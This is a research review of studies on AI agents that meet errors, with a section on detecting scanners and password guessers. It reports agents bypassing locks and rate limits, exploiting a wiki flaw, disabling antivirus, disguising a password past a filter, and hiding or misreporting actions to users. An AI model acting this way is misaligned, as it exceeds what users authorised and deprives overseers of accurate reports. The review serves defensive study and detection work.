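In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University measured how agents respond to ordinary errors. They ran each agent in a container, an isolated software environment that could intercept its requests and return simulated errors. The seven scenarios were a missing file, a script that needed nonexistent software, a web page that returned a 404 error (page not found), a page that arrived incomplete, a website that refused access after too many requests, and two cases in which the agent lacked permission to read a file.

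The researchers mainly tested GPT-5, using four harnesses: Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. They also tested seven other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in fewer runs, and ran a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. None of the prompts contained a harmful request.

The researchers sorted the unsafe responses into 13 behaviours. Four involve searching or collecting too widely, on the local computer or online. Five involve weakening or bypassing a security control, or advising the user to do so. Two involve reading or disclosing protected information. The last two are contacting outsiders without permission and making false claims about the work.

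Of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, 1,297 (about 65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user, and they omitted even successful ones 41% of the time.

The 65% is not a rate of probing, because it includes false claims and bad advice. It also includes some actions that an agent planned but never attempted, which would leave no trace at a target. And it depends heavily on the mix of errors:

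| Simulated error | Runs with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|
| Too many requests | 91.7% |
| Protected file | 89.4% |
| Missing file | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | 80.0% |
| Missing web page | 69.5% |
| Incomplete page | 14.4% |
| Missing software | 10.6% |

The two lowest rates may reflect what the user asked for. In the missing-software scenario, the user wanted to know whether a script had run, so reporting the error honestly completed the task. When the page was incomplete, the agent could still answer half the request. The other errors left it with nothing to deliver. The highest rate may include some runs where the agent was stuck in a loop, since the researchers count repeated retries against a rate limit as an attempt to get round it.

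Without errors, the same tasks produced almost no unsafe behaviour. In 406 successful error-free runs, the grader found one case of medium severity and none of high severity. The rate of harmful steps was 0.41 per 1,000 steps, compared with 66.8 when there were errors.

The researchers ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found unsafe behaviour at every level. Bypassing remote limits, gaining higher privileges and weakening connection security generally became more common as effort rose. Five behaviours, including searches of the local computer and of the web, also increased with each newer or larger OpenAI model, though these comparisons used far fewer runs.

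### One missing page, four harnesses

In the 404 scenario, the user asked the agent to analyse a data file that was missing from a researcher's personal website. The experiment used copies of the websites hosted inside the container, so the real ones received none of this traffic. GPT-5 attempted the task 120 times in each harness. The table shows how many of those runs contained each of four behaviours at medium or high severity.

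| Harness | Searched widely online | Contacted outsiders, or prepared to | Made false or unsupported claims | Weakened connection security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| Codex | 18 | 40 | 80 | 3 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 83 | 65 | 2 | 4 |
| Magentic-One | 49 | 8 | 1 | 26 |

Every harness ran the same model, so the differences must come largely from the tools and instructions each one supplied. A website owner would have been most likely to notice HAL. Codex more often made an unfounded claim, which leaves no trace on the website, and its affected runs averaged about 94% fewer steps than its error-free runs. A detection rule built around one product could therefore miss another that uses the same model.

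In an earlier trial, a Magentic-One agent running GPT-5.2 looked for a nonexistent text file on a researcher's real website, and its search spread beyond the site. It wrote a script to guess variants of the address, then used search engines, which temporarily blocked it. It then found the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One file contained a safety test with questions about biological weapons, and OpenAI flagged and blocked the account. University administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

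The website's log would have shown requests for missing pages, the search engines received automated queries, and OpenAI saw alarming text in a prompt. Only the transcript connected all three to a single missing file.

### When the agent should stop

A missing page may have a copy elsewhere, so some searching is reasonable. Impossible tasks give a clearer test. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) took programming repairs that agents could normally complete and added one of twelve obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent had no right to change. For each obstacle, they specified what an agent would have to observe before it could know how to respond. A program then found the step in each run at which the agent had observed this. The experiment covered eight models and 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

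Six of the obstacles required outside help. When agents faced one of these, they collected enough evidence to know they needed help in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and about a third of runs reached the step limit. In 3.89% of runs, the agent made an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test.

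Every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Most of its other calls also came after that point, but if unsafe requests had been spread evenly through the runs, roughly one in six would have come before it. In this experiment, agents turned to unsafe methods only after the legitimate ones had failed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues blame training that rewards finishing tasks, and suggest the same cause for recent incidents such as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

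The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs with unsafe requests after the evidence fell to 0.68%, and the share that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so these drops seem to be due to the explicit offer of help. Before they had the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of runs, and no other model exceeded 4.2%.

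Restraint is hard for current models more generally. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one calling for action and the other for restraint. The best model scored 59.5% on the pairs. All 17 models solved 36% of the tasks that called for action, but only 9% of those that called for restraint.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports a much higher rate of boundary-crossing. Lim and Neo took 100 real programming sessions and had a language model continue each one, writing both the user's messages and the computer's responses. When the agent tried to edit a file it needed to change, it received a read-only error. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 each tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

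These figures differ from 3.89% largely because the studies use different definitions. Lim and Neo count any attempt to unlock the file or write its contents by another route. Chen, Zhao and colleagues accept an attempt to change a file's permissions as a reasonable check, and if the attempt is refused, that helps to show that the agent is stuck. An agent might also interpret a read-only error as a faulty setting that it should fix.

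To remove that ambiguity, Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing or unlocking read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned that it had to work around it.

Stating the boundary also matters when nothing blocks the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as an authorisation problem, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which removing the statement of authorised scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

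Pressure to finish makes a blocked agent more likely to probe beyond its task. In the Claude Code pilot, Jha and colleagues turned on a mode that keeps the agent working until it meets the user's goal. The number of medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 to 52 across the same number of runs. In one run, the agent correctly worked out that the network was blocking a website and stopped, but the mode made it continue, and it got round the block.

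In *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), the security company Irregular put agents under stronger pressure in a simulated office. In the first scenario, a user asked for information from a restricted document on an internal wiki. One agent reported that it had no access. The agent supervising it had instructions not to accept refusals and kept demanding another attempt, until the first agent exploited a flaw in the wiki and read the document. In the other scenarios, an agent switched off antivirus software to complete a download, and two agents disguised a password to get it past a filter on outgoing posts.

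Irregular identifies four contributing factors: freedom to run any command, instructions that encourage initiative, obstacles such as "access denied" messages, and agents that urge each other on. The experiments show this behaviour can happen, but the report gives no overall rates. In the password scenario, the agents refused in most runs. Only the first scenario shows ordinary work turning into an attack. In the second and third, a malicious user made the requests but never told the agents to bypass any defences.

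### Model graders and staged obstacles

Many of these figures depend on another language model's judgement. GPT-5.4 mini graded the runs in *Agent Meltdowns*, and experts who checked a sample agreed with it on 96.5% of behaviours and 89.2% of severity ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 150 of the runs with reported unsafe behaviour and agreed that it was present in 82%. If that held for all 1,297 runs, the overall rate would fall from 65% to about 53%. This second check doesn't show how many cases GPT-5.4 mini missed.

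Lim and Neo had a person check their graders on only 30 sessions. In the ten locked-file cases, the person could reach a verdict on eight and agreed with the grader on all eight. Chen, Zhao and colleagues detected unsafe requests with fixed rules, which avoids a model's inconsistency. But the rules catch only the kinds of request they list, so their figure of 3.89% may be too low.

Every agent in a staged test meets an obstacle, so the results estimate what agents do after an error, not how often users will see that behaviour. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Most of the staged tests looked at different behaviours, but these figures suggest that serious misconduct is much rarer in daily use. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised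 actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it generated scenarios specifically to elicit them.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Lim and Neo addressed this by starting from real sessions, and a model judge could not reliably distinguish their continuations from the originals. Agents wrote something that hinted at suspicion in only five of 900 sessions, though they could still have had suspicions they didn't write down.

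### Is a wider search louder than a loop?

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) counted the denied operations that system owners see when an agent is blocked. It tested twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, with and without restrictions like those on a company network. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records contained at least one denial. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while those that hit a limit on privileges averaged only 1.4 privilege denials. Searches that reach out over the network may therefore produce many more visible denials than attempts to gain control of the local machine.

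Denials were also a better sign that an agent was blocked than that it was misbehaving. At least one appeared in 67.8% of runs on tasks that the policy had made impossible, compared with 14.4% of runs on tasks whose standard solution still worked. Many agents found legitimate alternatives. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it.

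Web agents make many mistakes that resemble probing. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 32.0% of their jumps to a new address led to pages that did not exist, and 16.7% of all their actions took place outside the required website. A few requests for missing pages may mean only that an agent invented some links.

A long series of requests for different pages that never existed should be more distinctive than a loop of identical requests, because ordinary software often retries a request but there is little reason for it to try dozens of nonexistent pages. The variety of failed requests may be a better signal than their number. However, a wide search can spread its errors across several owners, none of whom sees enough to raise an alarm, whereas a loop concentrates them in one place.

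An agent's search can also stop triggering alarms or errors once it succeeds. Irregular reports that in the wiki scenario, the website's firewall raised no alarm because the forged login looked valid. A similar problem arises when an agent uses a colleague's credentials, which happened in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions in one of Lim and Neo's other tests. In a simulated gym-booking system, Claude twice exploited a cancellation function that did not check who owned the booking, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, and a server that accepts such a request has no error to log.

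The defender's best evidence may be the sequence of events. If a user is denied access to a document and an administrator's account opens it from the same machine a minute later, the two log entries together are more suspicious than either alone.

The operator can compare the agent's actions with its task, but can't rely on the agent's explanations. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that a file was deliberately locked, removed the lock, described the step as routine and never told the user.

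Limiting the length of runs is a poor substitute for reading what the agent did. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every agent after ten steps would have prevented 20.0% of the runs with unsafe behaviour, but would also have cut short 10.6% of the successful error-free runs. A three-step limit would have prevented 69.8%, but cut short nearly half the successful runs.

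## How are automated tools caught by their failures?

Defenders were using failed requests to find hostile software long before language models could carry out attacks. They mainly looked for scanners, which contact many addresses in search of computers to attack, and for password guessers. Both fail far more often than legitimate users, who usually know the server's name and their own password. A scanner tries addresses that may not belong to any computer, and a password guess is even less likely to succeed. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) points out that an attacker therefore needs a great many guesses, and that the server can count the failures.

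In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) measured how often scanners fail at two research laboratories in California. The larger, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had 131,836 network addresses but only 5,906 active computers, so a scanner picking addresses at random would have found no active computer about 95% of the time. Of the sources already known to be hostile, about 99.5% never made a successful connection, partly because a firewall blocked many of the services they tried to reach.

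Detectors at the time mostly counted contacts. Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, flagged any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. Such a count can miss a slow scanner and flag a busy web crawler, a program that collects pages for a search engine. Jung and colleagues looked at the proportion of attempts that failed, which separated scanners from harmless sources much more sharply.

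### The sequential test

Their test follows each outside source separately and updates its verdict after every attempt to reach a new local address. Repeat visits to the same address don't count. The symbols are:

- Yᵢ is the outcome of the source's i-th attempt, 0 for a success and 1 for a failure.
- H₀ is the hypothesis that the source is harmless, and H₁ that it is a scanner.
- θ₀ is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the source is harmless, and θ₁ the same probability for a scanner. The test needs θ₀ > θ₁.
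- α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and β the lowest acceptable detection rate.

After n attempts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = ∏ Pr(Yᵢ | H₁) / Pr(Yᵢ | H₀), for i = 1 to n

The test flags the source when Λ reaches the upper threshold η₁ = β/α, clears it when Λ falls to the lower threshold η₀ = (1 − β)/(1 − α), and otherwise waits for the next attempt. The upper threshold limits false alarms because a scanner is at least η₁ times as likely as a harmless source to produce any series of outcomes that reaches it. Adding up all such series, the chance of flagging a scanner is at least η₁ times the chance of flagging a harmless source. Since the chance of flagging a scanner is at most 1, the false-positive rate can't exceed 1/η₁.

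Jung and colleagues used success rates of 80% for harmless connections and 20% for scanning ones. With these values, each failure multiplies the ratio Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. For a target detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Λ starts at 1 and rises to 4, 16, 64 and 256 with successive failures, so it crosses the upper threshold on the fourth.

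Most sources have some successes as well. On a logarithmic scale, each failure adds ln 4, about 1.39, and each success subtracts the same amount. If a source fails at a rate f, the average change per attempt is

f ln 4 − (1 − f) ln 4 = (2f − 1) ln 4

Dividing ln 99, about 4.60, by this drift gives a rough number of attempts before an alarm.

| Failure rate f | Average drift per attempt | Estimated attempts to reach 99 | Chance that the test flags the source before clearing it |
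|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.83 | About 6 | 99.6% |
| 0.6 | +0.28 | About 17 | 83.5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | No upward drift | 50% |
| 0.2 | −0.83 | Downward drift | 0.4% |

The last column accounts for both thresholds. An alarm requires four more failures than successes, and a clearance requires four more successes than failures. If the attempts are independent, the chance of an alarm is 1/(1 + ((1 − f)/f)⁴). A source that fails half the time will eventually get a verdict, but it is as likely to be cleared as to raise an alarm.

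### Results on real traffic

Jung and colleagues ran the test on a day of connection records from each laboratory. They left out sources that had tried fewer than four addresses, since the test can't classify them. At LBL they also compared it with Snort and with Bro, the laboratory's own detector, which flagged a source only after it had tried 20 addresses.

| Detector | Scanners flagged, of 121 | Suspects flagged, of 692 | Harmless sources flagged, of 2,811 | Average addresses tried before an alarm |
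|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 121 | 659 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 63 | 28 | 57 | 14.1 |

Bro's perfect score on scanners means little, because the researchers used Bro's own alarms as their list of scanners. The figure of 659 suspects is similarly weak, because nobody had confirmed that the suspects were hostile. The researchers called them suspects because more than about 80% of their attempts had failed. The test detects almost the same property, and the researchers admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The test's speed is better established, since the test needed about a fifth as many attempts as Bro to flag the same scanners.

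Of the 30 false alarms, 29 came from web crawlers and proxies (computers that pass on requests for many users). At the smaller laboratory, the test flagged none of the 96 harmless sources.

Harmless sources also fail more often on networks where computers and services come and go, because a legitimate request may arrive after its target has disappeared. Alsaleh and van Oorschot re-examined the test for such networks in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. Other researchers adapted the method to catch worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, combined it with a limit on how fast a computer may open new connections. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, applied a sequential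 test to the rate at which a computer contacts new destinations. That version could, in principle, also detect a fast, wide search in which most requests succeed.

### Password guessing from one source and from many

Counting failed logins works well against password guessing from a single address. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) cites an experiment by Heiding and colleagues with Fail2Ban, a program that blocks an address after repeated failed logins. Fail2Ban cut SSH login attempts by 99.2% and the average number of attacks per address from 101.1 to 4.6. The experiment used decoy servers with no legitimate users, so it doesn't show how many real users the rule would lock out.

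*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) used records of legitimate users from eight years of logins at LBL. People who eventually logged in seldom failed more than ten times in an hour before succeeding. The researchers therefore treated 20 failures at one server within an hour, with no success, as a sign of guessing. They examined the legitimate users who had passed 20 failures, and every case appeared to be an automated job that someone had set up with the wrong password. The accounts agent in the invoice example would have belonged in this group.

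A limit on guesses from each address misses attackers who spread their guesses over many computers. In *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, Haugsness (2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. No single address stood out, but together the attempts went through usernames in order, starting from "aaa". In *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned*, Hansteen (2013) reports that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, guessed passwords in this slow way for several years and attracted little notice.

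Javed and Paxson's method for finding such attacks pools evidence from all sources. It divides the site's logins into batches of 100 and counts the failures in each, Yₙ. Legitimate users produced an average of μ = 7 failures per batch. The detector then keeps a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Yₙ − μ − k)

Here k, which the researchers set at 5, allows for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 20. If hidden guessers add ten failures to each batch, the average rises to 17 and S grows by about 5 per batch. S passes 20 at about the fifth batch, after about 50 extra failures, regardless of how many computers made the guesses.

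The researchers then worked out which sources took part. They removed address-username pairs that had logged in successfully before, and searched the rest for what they call "coordination glue", such as a shared list of target machines or usernames. The first step flagged 99 periods, and nine were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking computers, and the method wrongly included only 37 harmless ones. Part of this sorting was manual, so the software alone did not achieve the low error rate.

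### What carries over to a stuck agent?

No published study appears to have run either of these tests on traffic from stuck agents, so their use for that purpose is an inference. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested 13 traffic classifiers on 209 agent sessions, 20 of them hostile. Seven classifiers caught fewer than half of the hostile sessions, and they had most trouble when the hostile work resembled ordinary tasks. One classifier caught 17 of the 20 and flagged two of the 189 harmless sessions. But the classifiers used the size, direction and timing of packets and did not count failures, and the researchers recorded the traffic on the agent's side of the network, not at the target.

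The inference is safest when an agent launches an ordinary scanner or password guesser. The tests count connections and logins no matter which program started them, so an agent that scans a whole network should look much like the scanners of 2004.

An agent that gets stuck later on is harder to detect. A scanner fails because it has no map of the network, but an agent may have made one before it stalls, so its failures occur at computers that exist. In Jung and colleagues' test, 40 failed logins at one server would count as a single successful connection, because the server answered and repeat visits don't count. To detect a loop or a fixation, a defender would have to count something else, such as failed logins or refused requests.

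That change also makes the test's assumption that attempts are independent less plausible. Under that assumption, a harmless client that fails 20% of the time has only a 0.16% chance of failing four times in a row. But if the accounts agent's stored password is out of date, every attempt with it will fail. If each login counted as an attempt, the harmless agent would trigger the alarm at its fourth failure, just after 09:02. Javed and Paxson found that legitimate users' failures weren't independent either. People who had forgotten a password were likely to fail again, while those who had mistyped it were likely to succeed on the next try. Agents can also fail several times in a row because they repeat mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that their penetration-testing systems kept issuing malformed commands even after corrective feedback, which led to access-denied responses among other problems.

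A newer form of the test doesn't require independent outcomes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes it for monitoring deployed AI systems, where each task either produces a safety failure or doesn't. The test averages the likelihood ratio over many possible failure rates above a reference rate p₀, so the defender doesn't need to know how often an attacker fails. It raises an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. If the test were applied to failed logins over a horizon of 100 attempts, with p₀ = 0.2 and α = 0.01, the average would reach about 155 after four straight failures, above the threshold of 100.

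The guarantee on false alarms holds only if a harmless client's chance of failing next never exceeds p₀, whatever has happened so far. A client with an outdated password breaks this condition at once. The guarantee therefore allows for failures that depend on one another, but not for harmless clients that are stuck.

Agents also mix failures with progress. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports six runs from January 2025 in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o attacked a practice company network. On average, 35.9% of its commands were invalid, yet it took over at least one account in every run. The sequential test would have flagged such an agent about 9% of the time if each command had been a connection attempt and only the invalid commands had failed.

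Many of those errors would never have reached the target. With netexec, a tool that tries logins and commands across Windows networks, 46.7% of the agent's calls were wrong, but the tool itself would normally have rejected about 85% of these. With smbclient, which opens shared folders, 19.0% of calls were wrong, and about two-thirds of these contained mistakes that tend to surface as network errors. Correctly written commands can also fail, for example because of a wrong password, and the 35.9% figure doesn't include such failures. The error rate in an agent's transcript is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate in telemetry.

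The order of successes and failures also matters. Deng and colleagues found that many failed agents had used their tools successfully earlier in the session, and some had completed individual stages of an attack. Jung and colleagues' test stops after its first verdict, so it could clear an agent during a productive start and miss the stall that followed.

A defender could avoid this by adding the floor from Javed and Paxson's running total, which would keep Λ from falling below 1. Early successes then couldn't cancel out later failures. With the factors from the worked example, an agent that fails half its attempts would trigger an alarm after 20 attempts on average, instead of having an even chance of clearance. However, harmless clients would never get a final clearance, and one that fails 20% of the time at random would cause a false alarm about every 560 attempts. A client that fails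 32% of the time, the rate at which web agents in one earlier experiment landed on nonexistent pages, would cause one about every 90 attempts. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much of the traffic is harmless.

When an agent changes method, its failures may be recorded in different logs. It might try a few passwords at the remote login, then request missing web pages, then try to open a folder without permission. Three separate detectors could each record too few failures to raise an alarm. Pooling failures by source across services, as Javed and Paxson pooled logins across servers, should help. But the defender would need a normal failure rate for each service, because requests for missing web pages are much more common than refused administrator logins.

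Pooling data across sources might also reveal many instances of an agent that share the work. Defenders could link the instances by a common list of targets, as in the SSH campaigns, or by a shared mistake, since separate runs of the same model often follow the same wrong path. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr proposed linking distributed password guessers by their software, because an attacker would probably use the same program on every machine.

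Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) show in *Say Shibboleth* that something similar is possible with agents. Using only records from specially designed decoy services, they correctly identified which of 15 models was behind an agent about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, they correctly identified the agent's harness, out of four, in 92% of runs. They did not try to link instances that were working together. Two unrelated attackers may well use the same popular model and harness, so a match would support other evidence of coordination but would not prove it.

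Researchers have already applied sequential testing to agents on the operator's side. *E-valuator* (2025) uses scores for an agent's steps to test, after each step, whether the run is heading for a wrong result, while keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. A stalled run might well set off an alarm, but so would any other run that was going wrong, and the test is not designed to detect whether the agent is hostile.

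## How do stuck human attackers behave, and can agents be told apart from them?

Skilled people also repeat failed attacks, especially when they don't know why the attacks are failing. In a log, their failures can look much like an agent's, so defenders need more than an error count to tell whether a stuck intruder is a human or an agent.

### Professionals among decoys

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers, people who test an organisation's systems by attacking them at its request. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Each participant worked alone for a day on a private copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. For about half the participants, the network also had 50 decoys, fake computers that responded to scans almost identically to real ones but on which every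 attack failed. The researchers told roughly half the participants, some with decoys and some without, that the network might contain deception. Participants returned for a second day under changed conditions, but the results below are from the first day.

The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic. At the end of the day, participants rated their confusion, self-doubt, confidence, surprise and frustration from 1 to 5. No intrusion detection system was running during the test, so the researchers later replayed the traffic through one called Suricata.

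Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results from 123 participants. Several of their measures concern EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing. Some real computers were vulnerable to it, and some decoys appeared to be.

| Measure | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
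|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks of any kind that participants reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue success messages, total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages, total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| Participants who saw a failure message | 19 of 34 | 12 of 28 | 16 of 29 | 16 of 29 |
| Suricata alerts for EternalBlue, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

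Participants with decoys reported significantly fewer successes than those without. Those who had decoys but no warning also saw nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group, about 188 for each person who saw any, compared with 59 in the group with neither decoys nor a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants kept retrying because they had no reason to doubt the target and so blamed themselves or their tools. But the difference in failure messages was not statistically significant, and a few very persistent people could account for it. Software counted the messages from screen recordings, and it may have counted a message more than once if it stayed on the screen.

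The participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the group with decoys and no warning, people with more self-doubt tended to suspect deception less (a correlation of −0.535). Confusion was significantly higher with decoys than without. No significant difference in frustration between groups is reported, but among participants with decoys, those who were more surprised also tended to be more frustrated. Some people who had a warning but no decoys blamed their failures on deception that did not exist.

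A defender would have seen these struggles mainly on the decoys. Every participant who had decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. Without a warning, the first alert came after about 21 minutes on average, and 22 participants tried to log in to a decoy. With a warning, the first alert came after about 12 minutes, apparently because people went looking for the deception, but only 11 tried to log in. Suricata alerts on real computers fell by about half, so a defender monitoring only those computers would have seen fewer alerts as the attackers got stuck.

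Traffic volume was a poor indicator of who was stuck. Participants who faced decoys without a warning sent about twice as much data on average as those who had neither decoys nor a warning, but the variance was four times as large. The researchers noticed that deception made some people slower and more cautious and others more careless.

Real intruders may behave differently from these red-teamers, who worked alone for a day and faced no consequences. Intruders often have weeks, work in teams and risk being caught. A related experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (2020), produced similar results with deception on individual computers. The deception stopped participants from completing a data theft and made them more confused and surprised.

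### Sunk cost and other biases

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute some of the wasted effort to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later funded a programme, ReSCIND, to turn such biases against attackers. According to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), ReSCIND grew partly out of a survey of experts on which biases attackers were likely to have. The programme has also supported work such as *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025), on the reluctance to choose options with unknown odds.

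The programme's GAMBiT project had 61 skilled people attack a simulated small-business network for two eight-hour days. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41 of them worked on a version with "triggers", false clues that each aimed at a particular bias. One trigger was a file that seemed to contain passwords. Others were accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights.

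Participants who encountered the triggers made less progress, aimed a smaller share of their commands at the computers that led to the goal, and caused more Suricata alerts. The evidence on progress is weak, with a p-value of 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups also took part months apart, and the researchers recruited 19 of the 41 people in the trigger group separately from the control group. The results don't show how much sunk cost contributed, because they combine triggers for several biases. One of the strongest effects came from a trigger for loss aversion, which tempted people to take a fast but risky route.

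*PsybORG+* (2024) shows more clearly what sunk-cost bias might look like, but only in simulation. In its model, a target seems more valuable the more effort the attacker has spent on it. The simulated attacker made about 15 attempts on one target, far more than on any other. Because the programmers built in the bias, this result shows what a defender might look for but doesn't measure how often real attackers behave this way.

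Beltz and colleagues also built "sensors" meant to infer an attacker's biases from choices such as retrying a failed exploit. A stuck agent would leave much the same trace for a different reason, such as losing the record of its earlier attempts. The inference may be difficult even among people. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* reports that GAMBiT participants' answers to bias questionnaires were statistically linked to their measured skill, so a sensor might pick out less skilled attackers instead of biased ones.

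### People and agents on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on the same live network of about 8,000 computers at a large research university. Ten professionals each searched it for weaknesses for up to ten hours. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agent systems and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs any number of sub-agents. The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

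People and ARTEMIS followed a similar cycle of scanning, choosing a target, probing it and trying to exploit it, but different obstacles stopped them. When modern browsers would not load an outdated server's control page, the people gave up, while ARTEMIS reached the page from the command line and exploited the server. On another device, eight of the ten people used a graphical control panel to take over a Windows computer. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface, so it looked up known flaws online, reported some minor faults and moved on.

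A person might have made the same mistake. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) set out to test human attackers for it. ARTEMIS may have made the mistake simply because it tends to submit each finding immediately.

The other agents often stopped early. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the human participants submitted findings throughout their time. Incalmo, which follows a rigid plan, stalled during its first survey of the network and found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task.

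Agents also made more false claims of success. Of the people's 71 submissions, 69 were valid, compared with 27 of the agents' 41. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with default passwords, but the site had rejected them and sent it back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues did not test whether the university's defenders could tell people from agents. The IT staff knew about the exercise and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

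### What sets an agent apart?

*SoK* (2025), a review of decoys and language models, divides attackers into scripted bots, autonomous agents and skilled people. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reports an early attempt to separate these groups in real traffic. The researchers set up honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, and hid instructions to language models in their welcome messages, files and command outputs. A scripted bot would ignore the instructions. A person could follow them but would need several seconds to read and type, while the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

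In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and only eight possible agents. In one of the eight sessions, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. Speed alone could not have identified the agents, because most ordinary bots also answered in under 1.7 seconds. A test that mistook one ordinary attempt in 10,000 for an agent would have produced about 800 false identifications, compared with the eight possible agents. Agents have probably become more common since 2024, but these figures don't show by how much.

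The table compares the three groups. "Measured" means that researchers observed the behaviour, and "inferred" means that it follows from how people, tools or agents work.

| | People | Fixed tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Inferred: several seconds to read and answer a message | Measured by Reworr and Volkov: most bots answered in under 1.7 seconds | Measured by Reworr and Volkov: test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds |
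| Variety of attempts | Measured by Lin and colleagues: most weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's reports | Inferred: a fixed list or script | Measured by Yu and colleagues: 35.7% of failed runs took a path that had failed in another run |
| Response to errors | Measured by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues: some people retried an attack many times | Inferred: only what the programmer planned | Measured by Pasquini and colleagues: one agent corrected a refused request in two seconds |
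| Tendency to quit | Measured by Lin and colleagues: people submitted findings throughout their time | Inferred: stop at the end of the list | Measured by Lin and colleagues: from under 20 minutes to a full 16-hour run |
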